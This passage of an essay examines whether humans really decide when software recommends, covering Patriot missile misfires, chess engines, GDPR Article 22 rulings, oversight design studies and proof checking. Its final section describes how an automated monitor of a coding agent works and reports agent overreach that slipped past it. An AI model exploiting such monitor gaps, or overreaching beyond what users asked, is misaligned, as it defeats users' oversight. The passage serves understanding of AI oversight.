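Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that in May 2024 the organisation found data the army had apparently published online by mistake. The data appeared to relate to systems for monitoring evacuations and projecting civilian harm. It therefore supports the view that the army relied heavily on digital tools, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target.

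### A minute to fire

American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire and lacked the communications equipment to get a wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that they had fired in self-defence, but that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

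On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. American investigators concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, emphasizes the system's automatic mode in *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons. In his account, the operators were ordered to make the launchers ready, and in automatic mode that was enough for the system to fire. A human approved the first launch and nobody specifically approved this one, but both crews were relying on the same kind of classification.

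John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for the US Army, later argued that crews who mostly watch an automated system don't get enough practice to recognise when it is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had a strong reason not to wait, because if the object had been a missile, their own battery would have been its target.

### Why some people overruled the tool

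The table compares the conditions in these cases. The Cigna and Lavender rows follow the news reports, which Cigna and the Israeli army dispute.

| Who | Information besides the tool's output | Time per case | Cost of disagreeing | How often they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County judge | Police account, lawyers' statements | A hearing | No formal cost | 24.5% of cases |
| Allegheny screeners | The call and the full records | Enough to open the records | Asking a supervisor | 34% of "mandatory" cases |
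| Polish clerks | The person in front of them | Little, according to critics | Rules that made changes difficult | 0.58% of profiles |
| Cigna doctors | No patient file | 1.2 seconds | A slower score on a monthly scorecard | Unknown |
| Israeli officers | Raw intelligence, which they didn't have to read | 20 seconds | Falling behind on targets | Unknown |
| Patriot crew, Tornado | No wider picture of the airspace | About a minute | Possibly their own lives | Not in this case |

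The judge and the screeners had independent information, enough time, experience deciding without the tool, and little to fear from disagreeing with it. These advantages tend to occur together, so the cases can't show which matters most, but they suggest that one alone isn't enough. The Cigna doctors had medical training, but it was of little use without the patient's file. The Polish clerks met each person, but the rules discouraged them from acting on what they saw.

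A small obstacle to disagreeing with the tool may not matter much when the other conditions are good. Allegheny screeners dropped a third of the mandatory cases even though each one needed a supervisor's approval. Pressure against disagreeing can also come from outside the organisation. Some Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. A low risk score may protect a lenient judge from blame, but by the same logic a high score exposes a lenient judge to more of it.

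A company that wants its reviewers to overrule a tool when it's wrong could change their files, queues and performance targets before trying to make the reviewers themselves more sceptical.

### Chess after the engines won

The developer had programming skill, could have taken more time, and risked little by refusing, but she had no relevant information that the agent lacked. Chess players who use an engine (a chess program) are in a similar position, because both work from the same position on the board. Chess also has the longest record of what happens to the human's contribution once the tool is better than its user.

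Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer, a format he called advanced chess. It ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the computers seem to have reduced his advantage, though six games are too few to prove it. He later explained that computers had removed his edge in calculating tactics.

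In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of humans and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov wrote that teams of humans and machines had dominated even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a specialised chess machine. He credited the amateurs' skill at directing their computers to examine particular positions deeply. Engines at the time still misjudged some long-term plans, so a person who knew their weaknesses could improve on their play.

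Human-computer chess teams kept their advantage over engines playing alone for years. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, reported in 2014 that the teams had won 53 games in a freestyle tournament that year and engines alone had won 42. Those totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many games each group played. Also in 2014, Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost 3–1 to the engine Stockfish. He had a one-pawn head start in two of the games and help from an older engine in the other two, where his skill did not make up for having the weaker engine. In a comparable freestyle event in 2017, an engine without a human reportedly finished first.

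Engines have since become much stronger. The best are now rated roughly 800 points above the best humans, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 99%. This comparison is approximate, since engines and top humans rarely play each other. A human who overrules such an engine in an ordinary position will usually be wrong. Buterin's claim that humans stopped adding value to chess programs only within the previous decade fits this record fairly well. If he is right, people kept adding value for well over a decade after a machine beat the world champion. That period might be much shorter in fields where AI is improving faster than chess engines did.

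Correspondence chess is the best remaining place to look for a human contribution. Its international federation allows engines, and players have several days per move on average. They can run an engine for days on one position, compare engines, and choose openings that make a quick draw less likely. The players are skilled, and nobody penalises them for rejecting the engine's first choice.

Almost all top correspondence chess games now end in draws. In the world championship final that the American player Jon Edwards won in 2022, more than four games in five were drawn. The draws could mean that the human adds nothing, or that the human finds small improvements that the opponent's engine then neutralises. Some of the remaining losses come from entering the wrong move or running out of time rather than from poor chess judgment.

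Suppose that 95% of games are drawn and that a skilled human raises a player's average score from 50% to 51%. Distinguishing that gain from luck with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 500 games. In a 17-player final each player plays 16 games, so one player would need to play in about 31 finals.

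## How courts and statutes decide whether a human decided

A court deciding whether a human made a decision has to rule on a single case, such as a refused loan or a driver's dismissal, using whatever evidence the parties bring. It can't collect more data, as a researcher studying chess players and their engines can. In Europe, many of these rulings depend on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing, a test set by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

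### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A typical example is software that refuses an online loan application. A company may let software decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

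The word "solely" in Article 22 GDPR leaves a loophole. A lender whose software refuses 500 applicants a day could pay a clerk to click "confirm" 500 times. If the clicks stop the decisions from being *solely* automated, none of the article applies to them. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that this qualification had long been a concern.

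European regulators tried to close the loophole with guidance that reviewers should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, added in 2019 that reviewers must weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), the ICO also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs.

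The second half of that condition protects careful reviewers of an excellent tool. They also agree with the tool nearly every time, but unlike the clerk, they can show what they assessed.

### A score that was itself the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

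The CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

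This moved the decision from the bank to the agency, so SCHUFA could not avoid Article 22 by pointing to a human at the bank. The court worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it to OQ, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't have the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the conclusion rests on a factual finding about how banks behave. That finding needs the same care as the judges' agreement with risk scores. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 900 of those 970 anyway because of their incomes and debts, the score changed 70 decisions, but if they would have refused only 300, it changed 670. The German court found that the score normally determines whether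 a lender makes a contract. But another court would need more than the refusal rate to establish that, such as evidence of what the bank does when a score is missing.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. An employee reviewing a score needs the same information, since it is hard to disagree sensibly with it without knowing what produced it.

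### Two employees in Kraków

In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another employed the person who acted on it. When a single company does both, a court has to examine what its reviewers did. Dutch courts had to do this when four drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud.

Uber said that its software only raised a signal. It said that a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols, and that two team members had to agree before an account was closed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*. The court did not test the claim, because the drivers had not contested it and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

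The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four drivers in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Uber said its Kraków team had investigated each case manually, but the court said Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, another London chambers. Requiring two people to agree doesn't answer that objection, because both may be looking at the same fraud signal. In Skitka's flight simulator experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone.

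According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block, then decided the case based on their conversation. Uber said it had interviewed the fourth driver before closing his account. This was not disputed, and the court found human intervention plausible in his case.

It is sensible to look for an interview, because it can bring in facts that the software lacked, as the call did for the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County. But an interview alone is weak proof that a human decided, since an employee can conduct one after making up his mind. Uber could have made a stronger case by showing how many drivers the team cleared after a fraud signal, and why. If the team had cleared 30 of every 200, the reviewers were evidently influencing the outcomes. With none cleared, Uber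 would have needed other proof, such as planted false signals that the team had caught.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court had earlier relied on much less evidence in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed a judge to consider a risk score when sentencing, provided that the score wasn't determinative. It was satisfied partly because the sentencing judge had explained that other factors independently supported his sentence, but he was poorly placed to know what had influenced him. The Amsterdam court's insistence on evidence beyond the reviewer's own account is better, though it requires records that a company may not have kept.

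### The fine of August 2026

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far again involves Uber. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from drivers in France. The authority found that software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare, without human involvement. It also said that software had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

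Uber denies ever automating decisions to permanently remove drivers. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said the suspensions were usually brief and called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, writes that the company has appealed, so the findings may not stand.

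By the authority's account, this was the easy case because there was no human contribution to assess. The fine could still make harder cases more common. A fine this large for having no reviewer gives companies a strong incentive to appoint one, but a much weaker incentive to give the reviewer enough time. The incentive to give enough time becomes stronger only if regulators also ask for the kind of evidence that Uber failed to produce in 2023.

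A Dutch foundation, WIE International, is pursuing a class action against Uber. In the summary of its claims in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, it argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses who is offered the ride. No employee could review each of those decisions in the seconds available, so if the claim succeeds, Uber could not comply by adding a reviewer. It would have to fit the decisions into one of the exceptions or change how it makes them.

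### Britain defines the term

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

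For most personal data, the Act also lets a company make significant decisions by software alone if it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies therefore have less reason to pretend that a human was involved than they did when a decision without one could be unlawful. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations declaring that particular arrangements do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out rubber-stamping in hiring, or to approve a procedure in which nobody exercises much judgment.

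ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March ("ADM" is automated decision-making), gives the most detailed criteria. The human should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
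- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. In the ICO's example, an HR manager receives an automatic flag about an employee's lateness, reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning.

The criteria apply to every decision, and the ICO says that spot checks aren't enough because some people would then get no human involvement. Suppose a reviewer has 500 minutes a week for 1,000 decisions. She can spend 30 seconds on each, or ten minutes on a random 50. Only the first could satisfy the draft guidance, and only if 30 seconds is enough for a real assessment. Her employer would learn far more from the second about how often the software is wrong, but it would do nothing for someone wrongly refused among the other 950. The guidance gives priority to protecting that person,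 which is right for a law about individual rights. A company that also wants to know whether its software works will need both kinds of check.

Many organisations may be wrong about whether their decisions count as solely automated. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digital data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. Many others label their systems "decision support". In a survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they check its outputs, and the assessment infers that many systems do keep a human involved. But SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, it found that many employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions. The survey answers are therefore weak evidence that the checks would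 satisfy the ICO's criteria.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. It will inform a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). The ICO also plans separate guidance on AI agents.

### Building oversight into the product

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias (which the article mentions by name), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify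 people at a distance, two people must in most cases separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties and gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

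Requiring that overseers be able to disregard an output is useful, since they can't use an option that isn't on the screen. The requirement about automation bias is much weaker. Skitka's students knew that their aid was sometimes wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A manufacturer could help the overseer more by putting the source of each claim beside it than by warning her about automation bias.

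### Asking people to do what they can't

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably perform the oversight the policies require. He said the policies then do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green wanted to shift the burden of proof to agencies, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that their proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan.

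The field evidence counts against the broadest version of his first claim, since the Dane County judge and the Allegheny screeners did overrule their tools, often with good reason. But it supports his remedy, because they were able to disagree under conditions that few laws require, and an agency can find out only by testing whether its own staff have those conditions. The ICO's criteria come close to listing them but don't include a test.

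The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, suddenly in control and confused, stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. The developer could find herself in a similar position if customers discover the refund rule and her employer blames her because she clicked "approve".

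Article 22 avoids this trap better than most rules because its duties fall on the company, so Uber is facing the fine rather than the employees in Kraków. Professional duties, in contrast, often fall on whoever signs. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers weren't a crumple zone, because they could have looked up each case in minutes, and they stood by the cases even after the other side couldn't find them.

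The *Mata* ruling also illustrates the best argument for putting duties on operators. Lawyers who know they will answer for every citation have a reason to buy software that links each one to the original text, and makers then have a reason to compete on how easily customers can check the output. I think this argument holds where the operator chooses the tool. A clerk in a Polish job centre had no say over the profiling software, so blaming him for its mistakes would have put no pressure on those who bought or built it. In cases like his, the duty should fall on the employer, who can buy different software or give staff more time.

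### The legal tests beside the four others

Courts and legislators have mostly settled on combinations of the four tests for who made a decision: whether the person had the final say, made a difference to the outcome, understood the decision, and set the goals.

| Rule or ruling | Final say | Makes a difference | Understands | Sets the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK rule for intelligence services | An opportunity to use it is enough | Not required | Not required | Not considered |
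| SCHUFA | Not enough | Decisive | Not considered | Not considered |
| Amsterdam appeal, 2023 | Not enough | The company must make it plausible | Not considered directly | Not considered |
| ICO draft guidance | Required | Required | Required | Designing the system isn't enough |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be possible | Not required | Must be possible | Not considered |

The test in the first row applies to the intelligence services and comes from the same Act as the UK's general test. Under it, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it, so the decisions of the clerk with 500 clicks would not count as entirely automated. Parliament evidently knew how to write a weaker test, which makes it harder to argue that a mere opportunity to intervene satisfies the general one.

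The law gives little weight to setting goals because it protects the person affected by the decision. It does not help OQ that a bank's directors chose a cautious lending policy if nobody looked at her application. Someone who wants AI to remain a tool cares instead about whether the operator's judgment governs what the machine does. A reviewer could meet all of the ICO's criteria and still serve goals that the software's makers chose.

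The ends test appears in one place in the ICO's draft. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software accepts or rejects cards on that basis, the ICO treats the decision as the human's, because the software only applies a rule that a person has set. The shop's refund software also applies a fixed rule, but the coding agent wrote the rule and no person had considered it. A few pounds on a refund is probably too little to trigger Article 22. If the same thing happened with software that sets welfare payments, an agency might claim that a human had set the rule, and a court would have to decide whether approving twelve thousand lines of code counts as setting it.

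## Designs meant to keep the user deciding, and what they cost

A law can require a company to give its reviewers time and authority, but the software determines what they see, when they see it and how much they have to judge at once. Researchers and companies have tried changing all three. Most of the changes take more time, and some also reduce accuracy.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

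A tool can hide its answer until the user has given her own. She can then compare the two, and any conflict gives her a reason to look closer. Psychologists call designs that interrupt automatic acceptance "cognitive forcing functions".

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One design made people choose before they saw the suggestion, another made them click to see it, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

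| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The three designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. Across all meals, forcing improved accuracy by almost nothing. Judging from the averages, people in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw its suggestion immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best helped them resist wrong suggestions.

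Everett, Bunning and colleagues found a similar trade-off among doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which tested 70 American physicians on written cases. The physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The three-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better, by nine points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among doctors who followed the instructions, answering first took about 90 seconds (15%) longer per case.

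When the doctor went first in this trial, the AI read the doctor's answer before giving its own. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor went first and 3% of those where the AI went first. So some of the AI's second opinions may not have been independent of the doctor's. A designer could avoid this by having the doctor and the AI both answer before either sees the other's answer.

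Average accuracy is higher when people see a good AI's answer before forming their own, because a good AI is usually right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion first.

Forcing designs do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found such designs made automation bias worse. Answering before seeing the AI's answer may also entrench a person's mistakes. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that those who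 were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after accounting for which answer was right.

Answering first creates a record of what the person thought, a benefit that accuracy scores leave out. In Everett's trial, the doctors' scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the AI's analysis. The researchers could count these changes only because the doctors had already written down their own answers.

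The developer could first have answered ten questions about awkward refunds, such as what to pay when two requests for one order conflict. Writing the refund software herself would have defeated the purpose of using the agent. The agent was best placed to think of the questions. It could have listed the choices it faced and hidden its own answers until she had given hers.

### Explanations that persuade

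Explanations often make users more willing to agree with an AI, though they are meant to help users notice bad reasoning. In Xu's study, lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of 12 images. Seeing only the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. When a language model explained the prediction, the gain grew to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1.

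The explanations still helped overall, raising average accuracy by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the bare prediction, because they made people follow a fairly good AI more often. If the effects stayed the same for a less accurate AI, people would do worse with explanations than with the bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the published study from the lead author's department, reports that wrong explanations did not lower experienced physicians' accuracy, while medical students deferred more. Experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but beginners may have little other evidence to go on.

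In another experiment, described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose participants who could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
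|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74% | 58% |
| The answer and the reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Showing arguments on both sides, a simple method related to debate, was the only addition that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers in this sample. But each group had 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so a difference of seven points could be due to chance. Participants who saw the reasoning trace judged just as many answers correctly overall. The one-sided argument was rated the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

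*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. This probably accounts for many of the cases where explanations failed, including one in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), where they did not help 457 clinicians recognise that an AI was biased. A page about the structure of the refund code would have given the developer nothing she could check quickly, but she could have compared the line "Requests for £40 and £60 on one order: the shop pays £40" with what she wanted in five seconds.

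A tool can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), when the model's prediction was inaccurate, clinicians instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. This reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, where the clinician misses something that is there. The experimenters also knew which predictions were wrong, information that a real product lacks.

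### Approving plans and taking smaller steps

Another approach is to have the user approve a plan instead of each action. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but people can also approve a plan without examining it carefully.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second had to say what would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got no extra questions. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants,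 the assumptions questions were associated with less accurate feedback. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful.

This evidence is too weak to recommend either kind of question, but an assumptions question could have helped in the refund case. The developer might have spotted that the assumption "Each order has at most one refund request" was false. But the plan would have included that assumption only if the agent had noticed it before writing the code, and many choices appear only once the work is under way.

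Buterin wants users to give input more often than a plan allows. In August 2025 he wrote that he was more excited about open-weights models (which anyone can download and modify) with good editing functions than about models that only create things from scratch, according to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*. He also imagined a brain-computer interface that would show him the work as the model produced it, detect how he felt about each part and adjust accordingly. These were preferences, and he did not test them.

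Continuous editing suits a picture or a speech, because the user can react to each part as it appears. But the developer would probably have felt nothing about the lines of code that handle double refunds, so an interface that read her feelings would have detected no objection.

The developer would still need 30 hours to read the twelve thousand lines if the agent worked in smaller steps. If she also needs five minutes at each stop to recall where the work stood, 20 steps of 600 lines add less than two hours, but 400 steps of 30 lines add 33. Shorter steps let her correct a bad choice before the agent builds on it, so they are worthwhile early in a job, when a mistake would affect everything after it, but harder to justify near the end.

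### Samples and planted errors

An operator who can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad. The chance that a sample of *n* outputs misses all ten is approximately

(1 − n/1000)¹⁰

If ten of 1,000 outputs are bad, a user would need to check a random sample of 258 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. With 50 bad outputs she would need to check only 57, but with a single bad one she would need to check 950. These numbers assume that she recognises a bad output when she sees it. If she recognises only half, the sample for ten bad outputs roughly doubles.

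At ten minutes each, 258 checks take 43 hours, while checking everything takes 167. But a sample of that size contains, on average, only two or three of the ten bad outputs, and the others go through unless finding one leads her to check the rest. Sampling therefore works best for deciding whether to keep relying on a tool, because it can give someone who has chosen to defer a reason to stop, which she might otherwise never get.

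An organization can test its reviewers by planting errors, just as it can test the tool by sampling its output. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, with software that occasionally inserts an image of a weapon into the scan of a bag. A software company could add 20 known faults to a month's changes and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 15, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 90%. The company has to remove every planted fault before release. It also has to invent realistic faults, and it can't plant a kind that nobody there has thought of.

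### Proofs that nobody has read

In a few fields, software can check an entire output. A proof assistant such as Lean tests every step of a formally written proof against a small set of logical rules. If the proof passes, a mathematician can rely on it without reading it, no matter how persuasive or untrustworthy its author is.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and acknowledged that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Outside mathematicians can rerun the Lean checks, so they don't have to trust OpenAI for that step.

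An expert who uses a proof assistant still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. This is easy to get wrong because formal languages have their own conventions. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a statement that relies on either operation can look like a famous theorem and mean something else. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof. If an expert needs an hour to check a statement and a week to check its proof, the proof assistant removes nearly all of her work and leaves the part that requires knowing what the manuscript's author meant.

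The same method works for some software. The developer might have asked for a proof that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid. The agent's code could pass, because it pays the smaller of two sums, but code that paid the larger sum would also pass if that sum didn't exceed the price. The proof would rule out excessive refunds without settling how to handle conflicting requests, the question she had overlooked. To write a requirement that settled it, she would have had to decide the rule herself. Machine checking therefore requires users to state exactly what they want, and many turn to AI to avoid that effort.

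### An AI that reviews the AI

Since August 2026, Anthropic's automated check has replaced most permission prompts for many Claude Code customers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, written about an earlier version, describes the general design. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them later. A separate model judges most other actions by comparing them with what the user asked for. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, so persuasive wording can't affect its judgment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

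The same account also reports how often the check blocks harmless actions, a figure missing from the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, so its high catch rate probably doesn't come from blocking nearly everything. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote that the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

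In data from real use, Anthropic reports serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated check and 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Those who switched on the automated check in May and June, before it was the default, may have been more experienced or working on safer projects. The data also came only from accounts that had agreed to share it.

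A difference in flagging rates could even reverse the result. Suppose the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions, and about six of those 100 contain serious harm. If they flag 300 of every 10,000 automated sessions, about seven of those 300 contain serious harm, so the automated check does slightly worse per 10,000 sessions. Anthropic could settle this by randomly assigning some accounts to each mode and counting the harm in all their sessions, flagged or not.

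Even if the check is much safer, the user may no longer be deciding. On one view, she still decides by choosing the checker. Users can decide in advance which systems Anthropic's check should trust, what it should block and which exceptions it should allow. The check also compares the agent's actions with the user's instructions, so what she asked for still limits what the agent does.

This view fits a user who has compared the options and written some rules, but it fits poorly when the check is on by default and she has never opened the settings, because Anthropic then chose both the agent and its reviewer. It also leaves out everything that never reaches the reviewer. The refund rule was an edit to a file inside the project, so this version of the check would have allowed it without review.

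When a second model checks the first, somebody still has to judge whether the checker is any good. A third model could do that, but it would need judging too, and this can end only with a person who is able to test the last model. Engineers can test a checker that blocks dangerous commands, because they can recognise a command that wipes a disk and count how many of these the checker blocks. It would be much harder to test a model that reviewed research plans or economic policy, where people might not recognise the faults themselves. A person choosing that checker would have little to go on except its reputation.

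### The price of being slower

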